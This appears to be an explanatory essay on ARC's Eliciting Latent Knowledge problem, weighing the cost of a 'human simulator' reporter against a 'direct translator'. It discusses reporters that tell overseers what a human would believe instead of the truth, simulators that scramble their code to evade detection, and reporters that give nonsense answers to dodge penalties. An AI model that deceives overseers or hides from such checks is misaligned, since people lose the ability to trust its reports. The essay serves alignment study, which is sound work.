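# Is simulating human labelers cheap for a reporter built on a superhuman predictor?

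## What are the two reporters, and why does their cost matter?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI model that predicts the world better than people can may represent facts that no person has noticed and no sensor displays. The problem is to find a training method that produces plain-language reports of those facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of alignment. They argued that the obvious training method could produce either a system that reports what the predictive model represents or one that works out what a human observer would conclude and reports that. The training data may not distinguish the two, in which case the outcome can depend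 on which one needs fewer computing resources. ARC worried that imitating the human could need fewer, but a counterargument holds that imitation also requires substantial resources.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of that AI is a model called the predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would show if the SmartVault took those actions. People watch and rate predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences to find one whose predicted video looks good.

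Some action sequences look good without keeping the diamond safe. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but doubt that it would work against plans too sophisticated for any human to follow. They start instead from the observation that the predictor must somehow represent the hack to forecast correctly what a hacked camera will show. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an answer based on that representation, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

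The reporter is the component that answers questions. In the simplest design, engineers attach it to the predictor as a second output, so that it can read the predictor's internal state. They train it on questions answered by a person, called the labeler. The labeler cannot reliably answer questions about thefts that nobody can detect, so the training questions come from easier situations, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious on the video. The engineers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

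### One theft, two answers

To test that hope in theory, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a model of the world as variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. "Theft" might point to "diamond on the pedestal", which in turn points to "diamond visible on video". It is easy to generate one possible history of the world by following the arrows, picking a value for each variable in turn and starting with those that have no incoming arrows. Going against the arrows can be very hard, because someone who has only the video must find the unseen events that would explain it and weigh the possible explanations. Working out the probable values of unseen variables from observed ones is called inference, and the predictor does it for every forecast. It fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of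 the video, computes the probabilities of everything else, and outputs the second part of the video.

The labeler also has a Bayes net, with different variables. A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, and the predictor's ontology may differ from the labeler's. In ARC's example, the labeler has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

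Suppose the search finds a plan that exploits a fact about transistors that no engineer knows. A harmless-looking pattern of memory operations corrupts the camera's memory, and the picture freezes on the diamond. A thief then carries the diamond away. The predictor represents all of this, but a person who looked at the plan and the predicted video would see only harmless-looking memory operations and a diamond on its pedestal. Suppose we then ask a reporter whether the diamond is still in the room.

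The direct translator is a reporter that maps what the predictor represents onto the human concept in the question. It goes through the predictor's variables for points in space to find the points the diamond occupies, then checks which of the labeler's categories those points fall under. Here the category is "inside a robber's pack". The reporter sets the labeler's location variable to that value and answers "no", as the labeler would on learning that location.

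The human simulator takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor, enters them in the labeler's Bayes net, and does inference there. Nothing in that net connects these memory operations with the camera, so a diamond in the room is by far the most likely explanation for the diamond on the screen. The simulator therefore infers that the location variable is "inside the SmartVault" and answers yes. It doesn't use the predictor's variables for the thief and the corrupted memory. Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in what the human should believe, while the human simulator fills in what the human would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

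The human simulator reasons its own way to an answer, much as a human would, instead of looking the answer up in the predictor. It need not be trying to please anyone, though newcomers often take it for a flatterer that knows the truth and withholds it. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* corrects this reading with the example of an AI that has no predictor and learns only from questions with correct human answers. Such an AI might well acquire the aim "figure out the answer", since "predict what people think" would add a step and save no reasoning. It would still fail on questions far beyond its labelers, because nothing in its training could have given it the ability to answer them. The human simulator is in the same position, except that the missing facts are in the predictor next to it. The two reporters therefore differ in what they compute and from which inputs, so it makes sense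 to ask what each would cost.

### Why the cheaper reporter may win

The training data comes from easy situations, where the labeler's conclusion matches the truth. Both reporters therefore give the same answer to every training question and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the labeler ever makes a mistake, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because they see several promising ways to make them rare and because the problem remains even when the labels are perfect.

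With the losses equal, something else has to decide. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step, may favor some solutions over others by itself. Developers can also add a preference on purpose, in the form of a regularizer: a penalty that favors some models, such as simple or fast ones, among those that fit the data equally well. Training then minimizes

question-answering loss + λ × penalty

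where λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. For two reporters with the same loss, only the penalty differs, and the one with the smaller penalty has the better total however small λ is. A common regularizer charges for the squared size of the network's parameters, which serves as a rough stand-in for a charge on complexity.

A reporter can be "cheap" in description complexity or in computation time. Description complexity is the amount of information needed to specify the reporter, roughly the length of its shortest program. Kolmogorov complexity formalizes this for strings of symbols as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed universal computer. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a random string has no program much shorter than itself. Computation time is the number of steps the reporter takes to answer one question.

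A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A few lines of code can find the millionth prime number by testing every number in turn for divisors, but this takes a great deal of arithmetic. A program that stores the first million primes in a table takes up megabytes but needs only a single lookup. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal view of the group's work, gives the larger example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play board games without any training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to specify the whole network. This description is short, but anyone who starts from it has to repeat the training before the first move. The finished weights take up far more space, but a program that has them can play immediately.

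A human simulator might be a short program that runs slowly and a direct translator a long program that runs fast, or the reverse. Penalizing length could then select a different reporter than penalizing running time.

### What a simulator has to do

Christiano has written the answer of an idealized human, one who makes no errors of reasoning, as a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

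Here q is the question, in ordinary language, and ω is the observations, which in the SmartVault are the video and the list of actions. A trajectory s is a whole course of events as the human would describe it, with objects and their movements over time. P is the human's probability distribution over trajectories before any observation. It covers how things are likely to start out (cars on roads, fish in the ocean) and how they are likely to change, which for most objects is approximately by Newton's laws. O maps each trajectory to the observations it would produce. P(s | O(s) = ω), where the vertical bar means "given that", is the human's distribution after removing every trajectory that would have produced observations other than ω and rescaling the rest to add up to one. Answer turns this updated distribution into a reply to q.

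Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeler's P assigns a probability of 0.99 to trajectories without a theft, 0.00999 to thefts that show on the video, and 0.00001 to thefts that the video conceals. The video shows a diamond, which rules out the visible thefts, so the formula lowers the probability of a theft to 0.00001 / 0.99001, or about one in 99,000. The reply is therefore that the diamond is in the room. But the predictor, whose model includes the fact about transistors, may assign the theft a probability close to 1.

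To evaluate the formula, the simulator must obtain ω by extracting from the predictor what the labeler would perceive (observation read-out). It also needs P and O, the human's model of the world, and must carry out the inference that the vertical bar represents.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues rebuild the problem inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and the same parts appear there as separate lines of code. Their predictor represents individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or travel. For each history of the grid that is possible according to the predictor, the simulator extracts the counts, runs human inference on them, and adds up the probability that a human would give to the object in question. The direct translator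 looks up the object's pattern of cells in a dictionary and searches the grid for that pattern, so it uses neither P nor O.

The human's model mostly adds description complexity, because its contents take up room whether or not a given question uses them. Inference mostly adds computation time, because a procedure that is short to state may take very long to run. Read-out could add a lot to both. If a predictor represents only particles, a reporter needs some way to find the camera's signal among them. In the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues assume that this extraction is easy, since humans create observations for their own use.

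The counterargument is that reading out the observations, representing the human's model and running the inference are together more complex or slower than direct translation, so training that favors simple or fast reporters will select the translator. Showing that simulating people is complex or slow would not establish this, because direct translation may be too. ARC fears that translation becomes more complex or slower as the predictor grows, while the human's model stays the same size.

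The counterargument has a lot to prove under ARC's strict standard. ARC's researchers treat their work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. As Christiano explains in *My research methodology*, any plausible story of failure is enough to rule a method out, even if nobody expects it to happen. The builder may reply that the story contradicts itself. Christiano gives an example from his own work, a story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating physics in full detail. The story contradicted itself because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it, but he then found a more complicated version that avoided the problem. Under these rules, a defender of the counterargument has to show that no coherent combination of predictor and labeler makes simulation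 the easier option.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net, but they expect real predictors to do something similar in places, and they doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. ARC accepts that its approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. According to its later overview, ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. A version of the counterargument that held only for typical networks would fail the breaker's test, but it would still matter a good deal to someone about to train a reporter on a real predictor.

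## Why was simulating the human expected to be cheaper?

Correct labels alone cannot rule out the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for training methods that judge a system only by its behavior and have no preference among systems that do equally well in training. The paper assumes that the model and its evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so an honest answer needs no translation. ARC is concerned with predictors whose variables differ from the labeler's. For those predictors, a preference for simple reporters could favor the human simulator.

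### A penalty on complexity

Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing description complexity because the direct translator could be simpler to describe than the human simulator, which is also the counterargument to expecting simulation to be easier. The human simulator has to contain the labeler's whole model, because inference may draw on any part of it. The direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. For example, it needs a way to recognize a diamond, but it doesn't need to encode the facts that thieves want diamonds or that diamonds rarely vanish by themselves. Developers could penalize the size of the parameters or use early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail.

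The translator looks even better by comparison if engineers train a separate reporter for each kind of question, or for only one question. A translator that reports only whether the diamond is in the room needs very few concepts. A simulator that answers the same question still needs nearly everything the labeler believes about thieves, cameras and locks, because all of it affects what the labeler would conclude from the video. A single trustworthy narrow reporter would also help with other questions, because engineers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

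ARC replies that the simulator's length is fixed, since Christiano and colleagues take the length of its whole program, including read-out and inference, to depend only on the human's Bayes net. The translator's length depends on the predictor, and they see no obvious upper bound on it. They imagine a reporter that gives the number of people in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to recognize which bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules form a body, and atoms and fields would add further layers. At some point the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even for a single narrow kind of question.

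They concede that this example is unrealistic and that we cannot keep discovering deeper layers of physics forever. They worry more about predictors whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and may have no short explanation. They find it plausible that translating the internal states of existing deep networks is already quite complex, but think these networks might mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

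An earlier post by Christiano, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, contains the same argument in symbols. The honest answer has a formula much like HumanAnswer:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the predictor's counterparts of the human's trajectories, probabilities and observation map. The new symbol c is the correspondence that turns the predictor's trajectories into ones the human could describe. The predictor already contains P′ and O′. The honest reporter has to add c, while the simulator has to add the human's P and O. The simulator can then use P and O to build a substitute for c, by computing what observations the predictor's state would produce and what a human would infer from them.

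Christiano called this argument "kind of shaky" because c and the human's model overlap. Someone who had the predictor's model and a correct c could use them to recover most of what the human believes. If the system needs a model of the human anyway, the bits used to specify c might save at least as many bits in specifying that model. He answered that c is probably an inefficient way to specify a human's model. People may have arrived at their model by something like a search for simple models that predict well, in which case a direct description of it is already about as short as it can be. There is no particular reason to expect a description that uses c to be as short. He thought it very plausible that the simulator would be simpler, but that someone should check the abstract argument against specific examples.

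*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano and which ARC's report later superseded, makes the simulator look even cheaper. It argues that because people ask questions in their own terms, any reporter has to learn the human's world model to answer them. The translator and the simulator would then both contain that model, and the simulator would need only a few extra bits to run inference in it. This seems to favor the simulator too much, because a translator has to know what "diamond" refers to, which is much less than everything a person believes about diamonds.

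### The crossing point

Suppose, using made-up numbers, the human's model takes a billion bits to specify, the rest of the simulator adds a negligible amount, and the translator is always 0.1 percent as long as the predictor.

| Predictor | Translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ bits | 10⁷ bits | 10⁹ bits | translator |
| 10¹¹ bits | 10⁸ bits | 10⁹ bits | translator |
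| 10¹² bits | 10⁹ bits | 10⁹ bits | neither |
| 10¹³ bits | 10¹⁰ bits | 10⁹ bits | simulator |
| 10¹⁴ bits | 10¹¹ bits | 10⁹ bits | simulator |

If the human's model takes H bits and the translator's length is a fraction f of the predictor's, the translator and the simulator are equally long when the predictor has H / f bits. A penalty on length favors the translator below that size and the simulator above it. A human model ten times as large would only move this crossing point from 10¹² to 10¹³ bits, so showing that people are complicated isn't enough for the counterargument. It would matter more if part of the simulator grew with the predictor. If extracting the observations added a fraction r of the predictor's length to the simulator, the crossing point would move to H / (f − r), and there would be none once r was as large as f.

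The result also depends on how the translator grows with the predictor. If the translator's length in bits were the square root of the predictor's, the crossing point would be at a predictor length of 10¹⁸ bits. A translator that stopped growing before it reached 10⁹ bits would always be the shorter reporter. The crossing point might also come later for real networks than for tidy ones. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues describe a method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters and on realistic, messy AIs with up to 10¹², because most of a messy AI's parameters would not belong to one unified model.

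The figure of 0.1 percent comes from an exchange between Christiano and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski had read ARC as allowing translators of unlimited computational complexity, and objected that this would make the problem intractable. He thought the solution was to argue that a correct translation cannot be too complex. Christiano replied that the translator might grow without limit as the predictor grows but always stay small relative to it. If the translator were always 0.1 percent as complex as the predictor, for example, training the two together would take little more computation than training the predictor alone. Christiano was speaking of computation, but the same arithmetic applies to length.

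Christiano also gave a reason to hope that the translator's complexity has a limit. By his definition, a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and predicts better as a result, so it must already contain some computation that uses the fact. The translator should not need to be more complex than that computation, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. The added amount is needed because the predictor may use the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever computing whether the diamond is "inside the vault", which the reporter would then have to compute.

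Such a ceiling would make an honest reporter practical for a developer, but a penalty on length could still select the simulator. With a predictor of 10¹⁴ bits, the translator adds only a thousandth to the total length. But it is a hundred times as long as the simulator, and the penalty compares the reporters with each other. To show that the penalty favors the translator, the counterargument needs a ceiling on the translator's length that stays below the length of the human's model however large the predictor becomes.

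Demski suggested a measure of knowledge that might help to find one. A fact counts as known at level L if some program can read it off a full record of the predictor's computation, and the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is less than L. Running time is included because information can be present but too slow to extract. For example, the text of an encrypted book follows from the ciphertext, but an owner without the key can't use it. Demski conjectured that any fact an AI's plans importantly rely on would be known at a fairly low level. A proof would show that short and reasonably fast translators exist for the facts that matter most for safety, such as a theft that the AI's plan depends on.

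A predictor can have a huge number of variables and still be short to describe. If it represents the world as atoms, one set of laws covers all of them. The translator may then be longer than the predictor, because it has to specify which arrangements of atoms are diamonds and people. But the predictor also needs a distribution over starting conditions, which can't be short because it must include a great deal about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem for the honest reporter but say the question isn't completely settled.

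They also describe a way to shorten the translator. Someone who can't say which configuration of quarks is a diamond can still say that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. A reporter could store those facts and search for a function of the predictor's state that fits them, rather than store the function. A few facts are enough to single out diamonds, whereas the simulator has to store everything the labeler believes about them. But the human simulator's way of detecting diamonds fits the same facts, so the search may find that method unless something rules it out.

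### The Game of Life

ARC worked out the argument in pseudocode for the Game of Life, whose rules are simple enough to state in full. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor forecasts using these rules and a probability distribution over the grid histories that fit the observations so far.

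The people in this world, who see only block counts, explain them with seven kinds of object:

| Type | Size | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | forms when two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
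| C | 6–8 | flickers between sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves horizontally or vertically | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

Players of the game call type D a glider, a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally. If a D is at position (4, 10) at time 30, people know that it will be at (5, 11) at time 34, though they don't know what it is made of. They use the types Active and Stable for anything they can't identify.

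Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. Both reporters go through the grid histories to which the predictor still assigns some probability. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that have D's cell pattern at that place and time. For each history, the human simulator works out the probability that a human who saw its counts would give to a D being there. It then averages these human probabilities, weighting each by the predictor's probability for that history.

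Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has two possible histories left: one with a glider, at probability 0.3, and one in which a different pattern produces the same counts, at probability 0.7. The translator outputs 0.3. If people who saw those counts would be 95 percent sure of a glider, the simulator outputs 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.95. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an example closer to the SmartVault, in which an adversary turns part of a solid protective wall into changing cells whose total count stays constant, and a simulator would still report a solid wall.

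(The printed pseudocode for human inference starts from the predictor's distribution over histories. The authors evidently meant the human's distribution, which they define just before it and never use.)

Christiano and colleagues compare the length of the translator's dictionary of patterns with the length of the human's rules for objects. If an object of type E had 13 million cells instead of 13, the only change to its rule would be that the number in the size column grew from 4 bits to 24. The dictionary has to contain the pattern itself, and they assume its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. If the objects are large enough, the dictionary can therefore be longer than the whole human model.

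Proportional growth is the worst case, however, because a million-cell pattern that repeats a block of a hundred cells has a short description. The human's model is also unusually short here, because one rule covers all collisions. If every pair among n kinds of object collided in its own way, people would need about n²/2 rules, and the dictionary would be longer only if the average pattern took more bits than n/2 rules. The example still works under ARC's standard, since the breaker may choose large, irregular patterns and few kinds of object, but these two points give some reason to doubt that real predictors and real people are related in this way.

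The comparison of running times has the same form. The translator has to check every cell of its pattern to confirm that an object is present, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator has to check whether a history of objects fits the observed counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people with larger objects would also have coarser observations, so the time this check takes would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

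The assumption that read-out is easy is safer for description length than for running time. A program that counts live cells is short, but it has to visit a million cells for every 1,000 by 1,000 block. In the earlier Game of Life post, where the camera covers 10²⁰ cells in blocks of 10¹⁴, counting from the raw grid would take longer than matching any object that fits inside a block. The assumption is reasonable if the simulator can reuse counts that the predictor has already computed for its forecast, but it remains open whether a simulator can do the same in harder settings.

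The analysis also covers the work of checking one human history against the observations but leaves out the number of histories. The following count is mine, not ARC's. Suppose an Active object either grows or shrinks at each step. After thirty steps it has 2³⁰ possible histories, or about 1.07 billion, and the procedure as written checks all of them for each grid history in the predictor's distribution. If one check takes as long as comparing a single cell, translation is slower only for objects of more than about a billion cells. With two such objects, or one object followed for sixty steps, the threshold is about 10¹⁸ cells.

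This number doesn't grow with the size of the patterns, so ARC's conclusion still holds for large enough objects. But the objects may have to be enormous, and the translator can often be faster than the analysis assumes, because it can reject a location at the first cell that differs. A simulator designed for speed also wouldn't list histories one at a time, and better inference methods could greatly reduce the count. The example is therefore good evidence that simulation can be shorter than translation, but much weaker evidence that it can be faster. The pseudocode doesn't specify how long the simulator's inference would take.

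### Arguments that rely on cheap simulation

ARC rejected many later proposals by arguing that simulating the human can be simpler and faster than translating. In early 2022 it offered prizes for training methods that might produce an honest reporter, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family. Several of the counterexamples apply only where the human simulator is simpler and faster than the translator, in some cases by a large margin.

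One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in only one, the translator gives different answers and the simulator gives the same answer. A simulator can get around this by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and using it to pick one of the explanations a human would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state but contain no information about whether the diamond was stolen. The extra step adds little computation, so where plain simulation needs much less computation than translation, the randomized version also needs less.

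Other entrants wanted to detect the human model inside a bad reporter, such as by training a second AI to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity. A simulator could avoid detection if its code were so scrambled that extracting the human model would be harder than learning one from scratch. Another idea was to hide parts of the input at random, so that a simulator couldn't determine whether the labeler had seen a decisive clue. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that gives the best answer it can under that uncertainty. Both the scrambling and the guessing require extra computation, but ARC assumes that the simulator still needs less than the translator.

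Some proposals train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the reporter will extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data, who can still be fooled. In the main counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), simulating such an evaluator is easier than translation. ARC concedes that a simulator of people with extensive AI help might be too slow or too complex, but says that establishing this would take a new argument.

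The proposal to train a sequence of reporters starts before the crossing point, with a predictor small enough that translation is simpler than simulating the human. Engineers would then enlarge the predictor in small steps and penalize only the change in the reporter at each step. Each update to the translator would be small, while switching to simulation would require adding the whole human model at once. ARC replies that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, for example by starting to represent cells when it previously represented gliders. The translator then needs a whole new dictionary, even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first. If that dictionary is longer than the human simulator, the penalty favors adding a simulator for the new method, producing a reporter that translates in some cases and simulates in others.

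Because some of these bad reporters are more complex than a plain simulator, the counterargument could help the proposals even if it only narrowed the gap. In the invented example, a scrambled simulator twice as long as the plain one would become shorter than the translator only once the predictor passed 2 × 10¹² bits. For predictors between 10¹² and 2 × 10¹² bits, a complexity penalty alone would select the simulator, but adding a test that forces scrambling would lead to the translator being selected instead.

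Other counterexamples depend on different features of the predictor. One proposal penalizes reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes slightly. ARC replies that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump. That objection would hold even if simulating people turned out to be very complex, although developers would then have less need of the proposal because they could rely on the simpler penalty on complexity.

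## Must the simulator translate to find out what the human would see?

According to the first part of the counterargument, the simulator's first step, observation read-out, is itself a kind of translation. If the predictor describes the world in alien terms, finding the picture on a screen in that description might be as hard as finding the diamond. The simulator would then have to do the translator's work as well as its own. Whether it does depends on how the labeler's evidence relates to the predictor's output.

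### When the predictor outputs the video

In ARC's base case, everything the labeler sees is an input or an output of the predictor. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues make the predictor a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarize data as a list of numbers and to rebuild the data from that list. One function forecasts the list, called z, from the first part of the video and the actions, and another turns z into the second part of the video. Training pushes both functions to assign high probability to what the camera recorded. The predictor therefore has a decoder that turns its internal state into watchable video before anyone trains a reporter.

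A simulator that can call this decoder needs only a few bits to specify the call. That number doesn't grow with the predictor, because a predictor with a thousand times as many variables still outputs video in the same format. Decoding requires no concept of a diamond or a theft, and it adds little running time if the predictor has already produced the video for its own forecast. Decoding therefore adds almost nothing to the simulator, so the crossing point doesn't move and the counterargument fails in this case.

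Christiano and colleagues hoped to use this easy connection against the simulator. If engineers changed the predictor's internal variables but kept the video format, a direct translator would give gibberish, while a simulator would keep working. They therefore considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsensical answers when used with any other. This takes few extra bits if the predictor has a short description.

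Engineers could also withhold the decoder. In the appendix, the reporter receives only the question and z, so a simulator can't call the decoder and has to contain its own. In the earlier example, the translator is always 0.1 percent as long as the predictor, so a decoder that was always 1 percent as long as the predictor would remove the crossing point. But the breaker can choose a predictor whose z contains the picture in nearly plain form. The simulator also may not need the whole picture, since a labeler who is asked about the diamond pays little attention to the far wall. Christiano and colleagues find some of their penalties much more plausible once they separate inference from decoding, but they expect essentially the same counterexamples to defeat those penalties.

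They also considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads. The predictor computes the video last, so reading the video would incur the largest penalty. But a simulator can sometimes tell what the human will believe without reading the video. For example, once a robber has rigged the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, the human will believe the diamond is there, even though the robber may not yet have decided whether to steal it.

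### Sensors that people cannot read

Suppose the predictor forecasts only the readings of several thousand pressure gauges and magnetometers. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether a diamond is in the room, so the labeler needs an aid, such as a program engineers wrote to turn the readings into a picture. The simulator then needs a copy of that program or access to it. The program may be long, but its length doesn't depend on the predictor, and the simulator can run it without any concept of its own.

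Simulating the labeler is harder if the labeler watches a camera whose video the predictor neither receives nor forecasts. The simulator has to find the camera's position and direction in the predictor's state and work out what light reaches the lens. To do this, it must translate the predictor's variables into surfaces and light, but it still doesn't need to recognize a diamond, because the same optics apply to a diamond and a glass copy. If the predictor represents molecules or fields, the translation has to cover the same layers of physics that make the direct translator longer. ARC's assumption that the simulator's length depends only on the human's model therefore does not hold for this kind of labeler.

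### A person who walks into the vault

An inspector could enter the vault, look at the pedestal and write a report. If the predictor forecasts the report along with the video, the inspector is another sensor, and the simulator can read the report without extra work. Christiano and colleagues treat inspectors this way. In the case that worries them most, the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself, probably with help from other AI systems. A simulator would then answer as a person who trusted the forged report would.

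Read-out takes much more work if the inspector provides the training answers but the predictor outputs neither the report nor the inspector's view. The simulator then has to find the inspector in the predictor's state, determine which way they are facing, and collect the light and sound that reach them. It could look for the written report instead, but then it would have to find ink or keystrokes. It might also look for the inspector's beliefs, but that goes beyond reading out observations. Finding a person requires a human concept. ARC's example of a translator that keeps growing counts the people in a room, and a read-out that has to find a person grows for the same reason.

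The inspector may not have a fixed place in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language, where the location of a fact depends on what else the predictor has noticed and in what order. ARC uses this example against proposals to confine an honest reporter to a few fixed variables, but a simulator that has to find the inspector faces the same difficulty.

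Using an inspector does not by itself force the simulator to translate. In easy training situations, the room looks the same in person as it does on video, so a simulator could match every label by working out what a viewer would conclude from the video it already has. To prevent this, engineers would have to stage episodes in which the camera and the inspector disagree. For example, they could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the inspector stands behind the screen, next to an empty pedestal. They would also have to vary where the inspector stands, because otherwise the simulator could store the inspector's coordinates instead of finding the inspector each time.

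### Predictors that forecast representations instead of pixels

Some recent predictors don't output anything a person could look at. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) converts video into lists of numbers, called representations, and predicts the representations of video it hasn't been given. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a model that isn't required to reproduce pixels doesn't need to use capacity on changes in lighting or background.

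Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Its encoder, the network that produces the representations, has up to a billion parameters. During training, they hid patches of each clip, and a forecasting network of 22 million parameters filled in the representations of the missing patches. If x is the clip with patches missing and y is the full clip, training minimizes

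|forecast(encoder(x)) − encoder(y)|

over the missing patches. The encoder applied to y is a slowly updated copy, which helps to prevent the useless solution of giving every clip the same representation.

They then froze the encoder and trained a second forecasting network, V-JEPA 2-AC, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the frames so far, the arm's position and a proposed movement, it forecasts the representation of the next frame. For a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, the representation is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 numbers in all. To choose a movement, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and searches for the movement whose forecast is closest to that encoding, which doesn't require a picture of the future.

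V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement from 8,000 candidates, or 2 milliseconds per candidate. Cosmos, a video-generation model that Assran and colleagues adapted for the same task, took four minutes for 800 candidates, or 300 milliseconds each. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and works quite differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra time comes from producing video. The speed difference still gives engineers a practical reason to use predictors whose output people can't watch.

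A simulator attached to V-JEPA 2-AC would have to recover what a labeler would see from these numbers. Assran and colleagues built a decoder to turn the forecasts into pictures they could inspect. They encoded single frames of robot video and trained the decoder to redraw each frame from its representation, minimizing the squared difference between the redrawn frame and the original. Training took 150,000 steps of 1,024 frames each. They then applied the decoder, unchanged, to V-JEPA 2-AC's forecasts. The decoded pictures showed the arm carrying a cup when the gripper was closed and leaving it in place when the gripper was open. The background was blurry, partly because the decoder was fairly simple, and in one sequence the cup ended up slightly too low because the forecast itself had drifted.

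The decoder needed only recorded frames and their representations, not labels or human concepts. Other groups have trained similar decoders. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes another one trained on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a JEPA with only 15 million parameters, and *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) reports that a lightweight decoder trained on that model's representations reconstructed held-out frames with increasing accuracy. These results show that engineers can recover pictures from representations, but a reporter trained only on questions and answers would have to learn to do this without being shown the target frames.

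Such a decoder can still be large. Assran and colleagues used a standard network design for theirs. The encoder of that design in their encoder family has about 300 million parameters, so the decoder would be about as large as V-JEPA 2-AC's forecasting network. If a reporter had to contain its own decoder, and decoders kept the same share of total parameters as predictors grew, read-out could easily require a larger reporter than translation.

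However, read-out's share should shrink as the forecasting network grows. The network is trained to output what the encoder would produce for the next frame, which is why a decoder trained on the encoder's output also worked on the forecasts. A forecasting network a thousand times larger could foresee thefts that no person would detect, but if it used the same encoder, it would still output the same kind of representation, and the same decoder would work. Read-out would need more compute only if engineers also switched to an encoder whose representations were harder to decode.

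The simulator may also be able to do without pixels. Assran and colleagues trained four-layer classifiers on the frozen representations, and one of them correctly identified the action in 77.3 percent of clips from a benchmark of everyday hand movements. A simulator could use similar classifiers to extract "a hand lifts the cup" directly from the representations. This requires human concepts, but only for things visible in the scene.

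A representation can also lack something the labeler would see. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a JEPA's training preserves what helps to predict other representations and discards what it can't predict. If the labeler would detect a theft from a small tear in a fake screen, but the encoder drops the tear, no decoder can restore it, and the simulator would get some training questions wrong. A direct translator might still answer them correctly if the forecasting network represented the theft somewhere in its inner layers, but losing the tear could also make it harder for the network to infer the theft.

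### Hiding part of the evidence

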